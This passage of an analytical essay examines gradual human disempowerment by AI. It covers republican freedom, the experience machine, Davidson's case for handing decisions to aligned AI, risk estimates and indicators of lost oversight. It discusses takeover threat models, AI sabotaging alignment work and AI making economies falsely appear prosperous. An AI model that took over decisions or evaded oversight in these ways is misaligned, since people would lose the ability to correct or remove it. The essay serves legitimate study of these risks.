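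His pessimism about human-run futures, if right, also means people have less to lose by giving up power. If humans would have achieved 10 percent of the best future and AI systems would achieve 1 percent, the loss is 9 percentage points, not 99. If the AI systems would also achieve 10 percent, nothing is lost on this measure. A comfortable but powerless future should be compared with the one people would probably have made, which might contain factory farms, wars over star systems or billions of digital minds that their owners treat as property.

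Moorhouse and MacAskill also explain why a future might fall far short even though nearly everything in it is good. Value may work like a product of several factors, so that one low score makes the total low. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. A comfortable future scores 0.9 on happiness, health, knowledge and diversity but 0.05 on autonomy. The average is 0.73, but the product is only 0.03. On this model, disempowerment could waste most of the future's value even if people kept every galaxy. That holds only if autonomy is one of the factors, and someone who thinks only happiness counts would leave it out.

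Bostrom offers a reason to keep power that does not depend on choosing among these views. People may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, so they should preserve their ability to find out and to change course. He imagines a completely reliable genie that grants humanity one wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might pick a future that looked ideal at the time but turned out to be dismal. A generation that handed everything to AI in return for permanent comfort would take a similar risk. If its grandchildren concluded that consciousness, freedom, or the number of people mattered more than their grandparents had thought, they could not act on that conclusion.

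This is a strong reason against any irreversible handover made soon, because people now know so little about what they would be giving up. It is a weaker reason against leaving decisions to AI systems that kept options open, continued to investigate what is valuable and gave weight to people's conclusions. Bostrom wants to preserve the ability to recognise value and steer towards it, which he says requires, among other things, greater intelligence, better coordination and uncorrupted values. It is not obvious that humans have more of these than a well-designed AI would.

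## Whether being well cared for can replace self-government

Arguments about wasted potential depend on how much a future could have held. A different objection to comfort without power applies to people alive now who have no interest in expanding beyond Earth. Even if they live well, others may wrong them simply by holding power over them, or their lives may lack something that comfort cannot supply.

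Imagine a country that handed its government to an AI system forty years ago. The system sets taxes, runs the courts and the power stations, and pays everyone a good income. People marry, argue, grow vegetables and write songs. The system has never mistreated anyone, but nobody can overrule it.

### A master who is always kind

Writers in a tradition that goes back to the Roman Republic would have said that these people are not free. The seventeenth-century English republican Algernon Sidney wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world". The philosopher Philip Pettit builds on this idea in *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple* (2002), where he defines people as free when nobody dominates them. Someone dominates others if he can interfere in their lives at will, whether or not he ever does. He can interfere at will if nothing forces him to follow the interests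 they declare, or would readily declare if asked. The degree of domination depends on how easily he can interfere and in how many of their choices.

The main rival view is that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this view with the example of a master who has a legal right to treat his slaves as he pleases but mostly leaves them alone. The view implies that these slaves have a good measure of freedom, which some people find deeply counterintuitive. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Pettit says that for the Romans, having a boss made someone unfree.

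| | Someone interferes | Nobody interferes |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone has unchecked power** | A cruel master | A kind master |
| **Nobody has unchecked power** | Fair laws that stop people doing some things | People left alone, with nobody above them |

Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner agree that the cruel master is the worst of these four cases for freedom. Skinner treats the kind master and fair laws as equally bad. Pettit thinks the kind master is worse, because fair laws limit people's options much as illness or poverty does, without putting anyone at another person's mercy. For the same reason, it seems worse to lose your savings to a thief than to a flood.

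By Pettit's standard, the people in the imagined country lack freedom even if they pay less tax and obey fewer rules than they did under their own parliament. He quotes the eighteenth-century writer Richard Price, who thought the point about kind masters also applied to communities. Republicans of this kind opposed colonial rule even when it was benign, and objected to the king having a veto over laws even if he never used it.

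Part of a slave's complaint against even a kind master is the risk that he will run into debt, start drinking or leave the estate to a cruel son. An AI system might be much steadier, and if its values could not change, people might be safer under it than under a parliament that changes every few years. But Pettit's definition depends on whether something forces the ruler to follow people's interests. Without that, people live well only by permission, however stable the ruler's kindness is. A reliable AI ruler should therefore reassure people who mainly fear mistreatment, but it would not remove the objection to living by someone else's permission.

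A defender could reply that the system's design forces it to follow people's interests, much as a constitution forces a government to. That seems right if people can inspect and correct the design. If they cannot, they are relying on whatever character the system's makers managed to give it.

### Where the objection does not apply

Pettit's account of domination requires a master, and some slow failures have none. Suppose thousands of AI-run companies respond to prices in ways that leave tenants able to afford less and less living space. No company planned this, and none could stop it alone. Pettit counts unintended obstacles like this as limits on how far people can use their freedom, not as domination. The tenants are poorer, but under his theory no one dominates them, except any official or system that could cut off their income. The objection is therefore strongest against a single benevolent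 ruler, and weak against the leaderless drift that Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe.

Skinner's republican writers regarded taking part in politics as a condition for staying free, not as part of freedom itself, and Pettit agrees. On this view, people could be free without governing if something other than votes forced the AI system to follow their interests. It is hard to say what could do that when the system is more capable than anyone it rules. Other AI systems might restrain it, but they would enforce rules that suited them, and people would benefit only where their interests happened to match those of the systems. A court could do it if the system had to obey the court and people had some say over the judges. Most checks that would work give people some way to change what their rulers do, and so include some self-government as a safeguard.

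A kind AI ruler would be an improvement, even on Pettit's ranking, for people who already live under a government they cannot remove, because it would replace a master who interferes with one who does not. People in a working democracy would be giving up more.

### The experience machine

A person might accept all this and still ask why freedom matters to someone who is happy without it. Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) is the best-known attempt to show that happiness is not all that matters. Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they want. They float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they come out briefly to choose their experiences for the next two. Everyone can plug in, so nobody has to stay out to look after others.

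Nozick expects most people to refuse the experience machine, and gives three reasons. They want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years has no character traits such as courage or kindness. They also want contact with a reality that people did not make. Kraut (2024) describes the machine's users as merely passive consumers of experience.

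People in the imagined country live in the real world, unlike people in Nozick's experience machine. When a woman there teaches her daughter to swim, the daughter really learns. Most of what Nozick wants to protect survives under AI rule, so his machine is poor evidence against comfort without power in general. His argument does count against some versions of it, and it would apply almost unchanged if people spent their days in virtual worlds.

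It would also apply to some people who never put on a headset. In a 1989 version, Nozick describes someone who never finds out that his critics and friends only pretend to admire his art and that his apparently loving children detest him. Few parents would want this life for their own children, however pleasant it felt. The songwriter would be in much the same position if his audience consisted of AI companions that praised every song.

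Nozick also imagines a "result machine", which produces in the world whatever results a person would have produced. This is much closer to government by a well-meaning AI, which might predict how citizens would have voted on a new railway and build the same railway, on the same route, without holding the vote. Nozick finds such machines disturbing because they live people's lives for them. This complaint would apply most strongly to things people do together, such as making laws and discoveries, because the AI would do those for them while leaving them to raise their own children.

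However, Nozick's thought experiment shows at most that people care about something besides their experiences, which need not include political power. Someone could care about truth, friendship and achievement and have all three under AI rule. A conclusion about self-government requires the further premise that people want to decide common affairs themselves. Some clearly do, but others are happy to leave the running of their apartment building to whichever neighbour volunteers.

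A common reply to Nozick's experience machine is that people refuse it because they are attached to the life they have. Someone who learned that she had been in the machine for twenty years might not want to leave it either. Nozick answers a related doubt by asking readers who would plug in to notice whether their first impulse was to refuse. He also insists that contact with reality would matter even for someone who did not desire it. A reader who doesn't share that judgment will find little in the example to change their mind.

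### The case for handing over

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that it "could be a grave mistake" to keep an aligned AI from making decisions for people. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues seem to assume that handing decisions to AI is bad. Humans, he writes, are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI could be much better in all these respects. It could also increase people's effective control over their situation by getting through problems that they would mishandle.

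Kulveit and colleagues warn that governments might come to see human decision-making as inefficient or a security risk. Davidson thinks this view would be reasonable by then, and compares human decision-makers to a ten-year-old making big decisions. He does not object to politicians relying on well-aligned AI to draft laws, or to a culture that people can follow only with AI's help. He thinks it would very likely be bad to prevent AI from replacing people once there is strong evidence that it is deeply aligned.

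Keeping people in charge means giving up some of the benefits of AI control. Suppose an AI system could run a country's hospitals so well that 20,000 fewer patients died each year. If the country kept human managers for ten years to protect self-government, 200,000 more patients would die. Pettit's example of the kind master does not show that self-government is worth those deaths. Someone who opposes the handover has to say how many deaths the citizens' freedom justifies, or find a way to protect that freedom without the extra deaths.

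Davidson's case depends on what "aligned" means, and he grants that it must mean more than not trying to kill everyone. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people or are what people would have wanted, but these can differ. A town may want to keep a slow, expensive tram because its residents are fond of it, while a system that maximised their health and income would replace it with buses. On questions such as abortion or immigration, people want incompatible things, and greater competence does not determine whose wishes should prevail. Davidson suggests that each person could have an AI that represents their political interests. That would be more like a better parliament than a benevolent ruler, since citizens who changed their minds could tell their AI to argue for something else.

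Davidson also assumes that people keep some power. If they own wealth or hold formal positions in the state, and truthful AI explains what is in their interests, they can push for decisions that are good for them. People in the imagined country can't overrule anything. But by his own account, wealth and high office may end up with a small elite. Everyone else might then depend on the kindness of a few people with excellent AI advisers.

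### Hinton's mother and baby

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argued that people will not be able to keep much smarter AI systems submissive. The only example he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wanted researchers to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would keep caring about people after surpassing them. He admitted that he did not know how to do this technically.

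The proposal that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child concerns survival more than freedom, and it is plainly attractive compared with extinction. But the analogy leaves out two features of motherhood that make a mother's power over her child acceptable. First, her power ends, because good parents prepare a child to manage without them, and by the age of twenty the child may overrule them. People in the AI's care would stay in the position of children unless they became much more capable. Second, other people can intervene against a human mother. Relatives notice bruises, and a court can take the child away, but nobody could do the same with a system more capable than everyone else.

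The baby also probably lacks control in the sense that matters here. Its cries change what its mother does, but she decides what they mean, where the family lives and what the baby will learn.

### When delegation is a loss of power

Chin and colleagues, who understand control as setting and achieving goals, make it possible to say what the baby lacks. They write the relation as a function of a goal and of the system someone uses to pursue it:

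f(goal, system) = yes, if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it

An entity controls a particular goal if it has a system that achieves that goal. To be fully in control, it must also be able to set goals freely and replace them when they fail or no longer suit it. A baby with a devoted mother controls one goal, getting fed, but it isn't fully in control because it cannot decide to pursue another goal that its mother thinks unwise.

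On this account, people can hand over decisions without losing any power. A shepherd with a good dog doesn't direct each sheep, but he moves the flock better than he could alone. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that more control in some areas tends to come with less in others. A firm that dictates every step to its engineers may lose the solutions it hired them to find. So Davidson is right that AI could increase effective control. If citizens chose the goal of halving deaths from heart disease, and an AI system achieved it in ten years when human officials would have failed, the citizens would have gained control over something they care about.

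Chin and colleagues treat humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future, so people would lose control when they could no longer change those goals. They arrange goals in levels, from daily operations up to the ideals that explain why people want anything else. A country could let AI schedule its trains, manage its hospitals and even plan its economy, and remain in control if it could still decide what the economy was for. It could also lose control while people kept many of the lower-level jobs.

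The result machine is a harder case. If the system builds the railway because it has correctly predicted that citizens want one, the outcome depends on their wishes, since it would have built a canal if they had wanted that instead. But they did not set the goal or do anything to bring it about, so by this definition they were not in control, though they were reliably lucky. The case isolates the disagreement between Davidson and Nozick over whether this lack of control matters if the predictions are always right. A definition of control cannot settle that disagreement.

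### Two countries with the same lives

Now imagine that the country has a neighbour that also handed its government to an AI system forty years ago. The incomes, hospitals, songs and arguments are the same in both. The only difference is that the neighbour's citizens vote every ten years on whether to keep the system, and can dismiss it. They have kept it every time.

| How to judge the two countries | Country that cannot take power back | Country that can |
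|---|---|---|
| **Only experiences matter** | Equally good | Equally good |
| **Pettit: nobody should have unchecked power** | Dominated by a kind master | Much freer, since the vote gives the system a reason to follow people's interests |
| **Nozick: people should really choose** | A past generation made the choice | Each generation makes it |
| **Chin and colleagues: people should be able to reset goals** | Not in control | In control, though they delegate nearly everything |
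| **Sienicki and Sienicki: people should keep a realistic way back** | Permanently disempowered | Not disempowered |

For Sienicki and Sienicki, meaningful influence requires a practical ability to shape important aims, challenge decisions and revise the arrangement. People can have this ability without supervising every action or understanding every part of a system. The neighbour's citizens have it even in years when they don't use it.

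They also separate how much influence people have now from how likely they are to avoid losing it for good. A country that gave an AI system full powers for thirty years, with an end date that the system could not alter, would have almost no influence in the meantime but would not be permanently disempowered. Similarly, a patient under anaesthetic has no control during surgery but is not enslaved.

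Being able to dismiss the system also has practical value. Suppose, for illustration, an AI system that governs well has a 2 percent chance each decade of starting to govern badly. Over a century, the first country, which cannot remove its system, has about an 18 percent chance of ending up under bad government. If the neighbour's citizens notice the change and dismiss the system four times out of five, their chance of being stuck with a bad one is about 4 percent.

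Davidson could reply that citizens make mistakes. If there were also a 2 percent chance each decade that a demagogue persuaded them to dismiss a system that was governing well, the neighbour's risk of failure would be 2.4 percent a decade, against 2 percent for the first country. But the neighbour could reappoint the system once people regretted dismissing it, while the first country could not undo its failure. The power to dismiss the system is therefore worth most when AI systems might fail badly and people can repair their own mistakes, and worth least when voters could do something irreversible, such as start a nuclear war, before they changed their minds.

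A right to take power back can also become useless if people lose the skills they need to exercise it. Chin and colleagues describe the case of Klarna, a payments company that let an AI assistant do work it compared to that of 700 customer service agents. Service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive promised to hire people again. Klarna could reverse its decision because there were still people who knew how to answer customers' questions, but forty years later there might not be. Chin and colleagues also report randomised trials in which people solved problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. In a test on fractions, those people solved 57 percent of the problems, compared with 73 percent among people who had never had the assistant. If a short session can have this effect on fractions, a generation without practice could lose much of the skill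 needed to run a power grid.

People may also stop using a power they still hold. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people read as mocking the country's democracy movement. According to the company's investigation, a generative AI tool produced the slogan. Seven people took part in the campaign's four-stage approval process, and some reportedly signed without opening the attachments. The slogan was reportedly added later and never submitted for approval. A national vote on whether to keep an AI government could become a similar formality, particularly if most voters learned about the system from the system itself.

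Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI responsibility in steps, keeping a fallback and demoting systems that do worse than what they replaced. A country could test its own fallback by having people run the courts, the tax office or a regional power grid without the AI system for one week a year, and publishing what went wrong. This would cost money that a rival country could save by skipping the exercise. But it would test whether citizens could still do the work if they voted to take it back, which neither the constitution nor a satisfaction survey could show.

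## How the judgment changes the urgency of the threat

A country that practises running its tax office without AI pays for the exercise every year. Whether this is worth the money depends on how likely people are to lose power for good, and on how bad that would be. Two people who agree about every probability can still recommend very different budgets if one of them thinks a comfortable life without power is nearly as good as a life with it.

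### One forecast, several expected losses

Suppose two researchers both give humanity a 5 percent chance of extinction, a 30 percent chance of comfortable powerlessness and a 65 percent chance of a good future in which people keep their influence. Extinction loses all the value of the good future. Comfortable powerlessness loses only the part that it lacks. If *v* is its value as a fraction of a good future's value, then:

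expected loss = 5% + 30% × (1 − *v*)

A researcher who thinks a good life for some population is enough would set *v* at 1 and expect to lose 5 percent. One who accepts the rough logarithmic figure of 56 percent for humanity's four galaxies would expect to lose about 18 percent. One who thinks value is proportional to resources would set *v* at almost zero and expect to lose 35 percent, seven times as much as the first.

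They would also disagree about what to work on. Imagine one project that cuts the chance of extinction from 5 to 4 percent, and another that cuts the chance of comfortable powerlessness from 30 to 27 percent. The first saves 1 percent of a good future's value whatever *v* is. The second saves nothing if *v* is 1, about 1.3 percent if *v* is 0.56, and 3 percent if *v* is zero, so the second is the better choice whenever *v* is below two thirds. A third project might give AI systems just enough care for people to keep them alive, turning some extinctions into comfortable powerlessness. That project would be worthless to someone who sets *v* at zero, and as good as solving the whole problem to someone who sets it at 1.

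The value of comfort also depends on how long it lasts. Someone might think comfortable powerlessness is as good as a good future, yet see a 40 percent chance that it ends early in extinction. If an early end loses nearly everything, she should set *v* at about 0.6 and expect to lose 17 percent. This is almost the same as the logarithmic result, but she would change her mind for different reasons. Evidence that AI systems would keep caring about people should reassure her, but not someone who objects that humanity would have only four galaxies.

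### What published estimates count

Readers cannot do this calculation with most published estimates, which combine the two outcomes or omit one. Christiano gave unusually detailed figures in 2023, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, with 15 points from systems that humans build and 7 from smarter systems that those systems build later. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, by which he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete, at 20 percent. Takeover accounted for 11 of those points, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for 9.

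His largest figure was a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years. It is the sum of the 22 percent for takeover, the 9 percent for other mass death and 15 percent for other mistakes, such as people driving themselves crazy or creating a permanent dystopia. Subtracting the 20 percent for mass death leaves 26 percent for damaged futures in which most people are still alive. Christiano did not break down that 26 percent by how well the survivors live. In the discussion of his estimates, another contributor guessed that many people would have reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers they pictured.

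The other 54 percent is not all good either. A comment on Christiano's model gives the example of one immortal dictator whom AI keeps in power. Whether that permanently ruins the future would depend on the dictator's psychology. Christiano warned that his numbers were imprecise and that he might answer 33, 50 or 66 percent on different days.

Nesov gives rough odds of 20 percent for extinction, 2 percent for a good future and 1 percent for a seriously warped one, which leaves about 77 percent for comfort without power. That 77 percent includes outcomes in which AI systems let everyone die and recreate humanity later, which he does not count as extinction.

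| Value of surviving without power | Illustrative forecast | Christiano, 2023 | Nesov |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as a good future | 5% | 20% | 21% |
| 56% as good | 18% | 31% | 55% |
| Worth nothing | 35% | 46% | 98% |

These expected losses treat mass death, extinction and warped futures as total losses, and everything outside the damaged futures as good. The top row does not represent Christiano's view, since he counts the full 46 percent as damage. Nesov's column has the widest range because he gives comfort without power the highest probability. Someone who accepted all his probabilities could conclude that disaster has a one in five chance or is nearly certain, depending on how they judge comfort without power.

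The best-known survey asks about extinction and disempowerment in a single question, so its results don't separate the two. AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording and the 2023 results, a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median rose to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent in the latest round. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

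The word "similarly" makes the answers ambiguous. A researcher with the illustrative forecast would answer 35 percent if she considered comfortable powerlessness as severe as extinction, and 5 percent if she did not. A rise in the median from 5 to 10 percent could therefore mean that researchers think extinction is more likely than they did before, that they think powerlessness is more likely, or that they think powerlessness is worse.

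IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that between 41 and 51 percent of respondents in the 2023 round gave extinction or permanent disempowerment more than a 10 percent chance, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question. On a separate question, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example. The similar results suggest that mentioning disempowerment did not greatly increase the number of worried researchers, but those who consider permanent disempowerment extremely bad could have counted it in both answers.

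The answers also vary widely. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents to the latest survey gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. Only about 10 percent of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied. They had all published at leading academic venues, so people at the top AI companies, which now publish less, are probably underrepresented. Critics also doubt that AI researchers have any special ability to forecast what happens to a whole society.

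When AI Impacts asks researchers separately about losing influence, many say they are concerned. Portfolio reports that 77 percent saw large-scale manipulation of public opinion over the next thirty years as a substantial or extreme concern. About 70 percent said the same of authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. These answers measure concern, not probability, but they suggest that researchers worry about more than extinction.

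Other forecasters define catastrophe in ways that exclude the case where people are comfortable but powerless, or mix it with unrelated harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly. The institute counted only events that kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, so a world where everyone lived to a hundred but nobody could change a law would not count.

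The same experts gave a roughly 25 percent chance that, with rapid progress, two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. That forecast is about power passing to human rulers, so it covers only some of the ways people could lose influence.

MIT researchers used a broader definition of catastrophe with a panel of 272 experts. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that the panel counted as catastrophic more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports an 18 percent estimate for catastrophic harm from AI-driven concentration of power. A loss of democracy could meet this definition even if people grew richer, but so could a financial crash that left democracy intact, and the 18 percent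 estimate does not separate the two.

### The case for dealing with it later

Even people who agree on the probabilities and on *v* can disagree about when to act. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that most work on the slow problem can wait. People may notice an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup only when it is too late to respond, and powerful people or AI systems would be fighting to make it succeed. With a gradual loss of influence, people would have years to watch it happen, would understand it far better once it had begun, and could use powerful AI to respond. If everyone were becoming absolutely disempowered, everyone would have a very strong reason to stop it.

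Davidson adds that the problem might not last. In his view, slow failure is most distinctive when AI systems remain somewhat misaligned, neither plotting against people nor fully serving them. Meanwhile, millions of superintelligent systems, thinking over a hundred times faster than people, would work on alignment for years. If those systems were good enough to make progress, each improvement would help produce the next. If they deliberately sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. Davidson accepts that partial misalignment could persist, for example if companies knew how to make truthful AI and chose not to.

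He also expects agreement to be fairly easy because a few governments and companies lead in AI. They would deal with one another repeatedly, so a government that broke an agreement could expect the others to retaliate. Truthful AI could warn all of them about where they were heading.

Whether waiting is wise depends on whether people will still be able to act later. Suppose an effort made now would cut the 30 percent chance of comfortable powerlessness by 10 percentage points. The same effort in ten years, with better tools, would cut it by 15 points, but only if people could still change course. Waiting is better only if the chance that they still can is above two thirds. If the later tools were three times as effective as today's, a chance above one third would be enough.

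Recent warnings about sudden loss of control strengthen part of Davidson's argument. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks people could very soon lose control of AI, with disastrous results and no way to regain it. If he is right, researchers who could work on either problem have a good reason to start with the sudden one. But the sudden problem being closer does not show that people could still solve the slow one afterwards.

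### How the chance to act could pass

Rising incomes would weaken the motive to act. In the calculation with two growth rates, human income is 22 percent higher after ten years, while the human share of the economy has fallen from 90 to 64 percent. Few voters would accept a costly reform of an economy that was making them richer, especially if AI systems also worked to make it look prosperous, as in Christiano's 2019 story. Davidson is probably right that people facing destitution would have an overwhelming reason to act. By then, though, they might no longer do essential work or pay taxes that they could withhold as leverage.

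The same calculation shows how early people might have to start a reform. Suppose they can change course while they direct at least half of the economy, which they do for about the first thirteen and a half years, and a major reform takes ten years to agree and enforce. They would have to begin no later than three and a half years in, when the human share would still be about 84 percent and incomes would be 7 percent higher than at the start. A government that waited for the share to fall to 75 percent would begin after nearly seven years and have only about seven left.

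The halfway point is arbitrary, and the speed of the shift matters more. If AI-directed output grew 5 percent a year instead of 20, people would direct at least half of the economy for about 76 years. Davidson's advice would then be sensible, since people would have decades to develop better tools and gather evidence before the deadline. His argument is weakest when AI-directed output grows quickly.

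A falling human share would also give people no obvious warning. In June 2026, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. One order was enough because the government could name the products. A falling human share would involve thousands of ordinary purchases, contracts and staffing decisions, and no official could identify the one that should have been refused.

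Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that visible emergencies would draw governments away from the slow problem. AI systems that select news to hold attention would favour dramatic events over slow changes, and officials would move money and staff to whatever the public was upset about. For example, a finance ministry might have ten economists studying who controls automated companies. It lends four of them to work on a banking crisis, and two more resign over the constant interruptions. The unit can then no longer do its work, though nobody decided to close it.

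In Sahoo's account, this loss of expertise makes the next transfer of decisions to AI look more reasonable, which erodes expertise further. AI systems keep applying the values that people gave them years earlier, and officials no longer have the skill to challenge them. Elections continue and legislatures still pass budgets, but legislators mostly approve what the systems recommend. By the time the loss is visible, people can no longer reverse it.

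Sahoo simulated this process and found that within 15 to 20 years, people's capacity to govern fell too low to recover. Safeguards such as public registers for challenging AI decisions delayed this to 25 to 35 years but did not prevent it. No government has yet worked alongside AI of this kind, so nobody can check those dates against experience, and the result depends on how Sahoo chose to model institutions. Even taken at face value, the simulation partly supports Davidson, because a decade's delay could be very valuable if tools for solving the problem improve quickly in that time.

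Some institutions already resist pressure to put emergencies first. Many central banks are legally independent so that they can fight slow inflation when politicians would rather spend before an election. Sahoo proposes similar protection for agencies that work on long-term risks, with budgets that only a supermajority could change. Sahoo also wants some important decisions reserved for people even when AI would make them faster. These measures would take time and money, and Davidson would object to reserving decisions for people if well-aligned AI could make them better.

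Neglect may also come from how researchers divide up the subject. The blogger jesswhittles suspects that people who worry about extreme risks from AI see job losses as someone else's field and not as especially neglected. People who work on job losses mostly ask how workers will get money. Both groups can therefore be active while neither studies how people lose power when they lose their jobs.

Delay does more harm to some measures than to others. A government could set the rate of a tax on AI companies more sensibly in ten years, once it knew who was earning what, but a public stake in those companies would probably cost much more by then. It would also be easier to give citizens a legal right to replace an AI system before hospitals and courts depended on it. Delay would also leave permanent gaps in the statistics, since nobody can go back and collect them for earlier years.

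### Signs of lost influence while incomes rise

Most figures that governments already publish could improve throughout a slow failure. A country's democracy score might also stay high if elections were free but the winners had little left to decide. Better indicators would measure whether people's decisions still change what happens. The AI share of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues propose is a good start, because it can rise even while every household's income is rising.

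| What to measure | What lost influence would look like | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending that humans direct | Falls while average income rises | Spending that an AI controls may count as its human owner's |
| Share of government revenue that depends on people's work | Falls while public services improve | Strong institutions may still protect people, as in Norway |
| Deliberate mistakes that officials catch in AI recommendations | Fewer each year, though services run smoothly | Officials may learn to recognise the test cases |
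| Time needed to replace an AI system | Grows from weeks to years | A rehearsal may leave out the hardest tasks |
| Laws that change after majority opinion changes | Fewer, unless AI advisers already favoured the change | AI-written news may have changed the opinion first |
| Output lost when workers strike | Falls towards zero while pay stays good | Strikes may be rare because workers are content |

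Counting how often people overrule AI is not enough to show whether they are still checking it. If officials approve 99 percent of a system's recommendations, the system may be excellent or the officials may have stopped reading. The test with deliberate mistakes helps distinguish the two. A ministry could add 50 harmful errors to every 5,000 recommendations and remove any that officials missed before those errors took effect. If officials caught 45 of every 50 in one year and 15 of every 50 five years later, they would have lost much of their ability or willingness to check, even if no citizen had noticed a worse service.

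No single measure would prove that people had lost control. A country that had delegated a great deal but could take it back might have a low human share of spending and almost no strikes, yet still be able to replace its systems within weeks and change its laws when voters changed their minds. If replacement took years and laws no longer followed public opinion, rising incomes would be no reassurance that people still held power. Statisticians would need to collect these figures without relying on the systems being measured, because a government or company that wanted to appear accountable would have a reason to improve the numbers without becoming more accountable.
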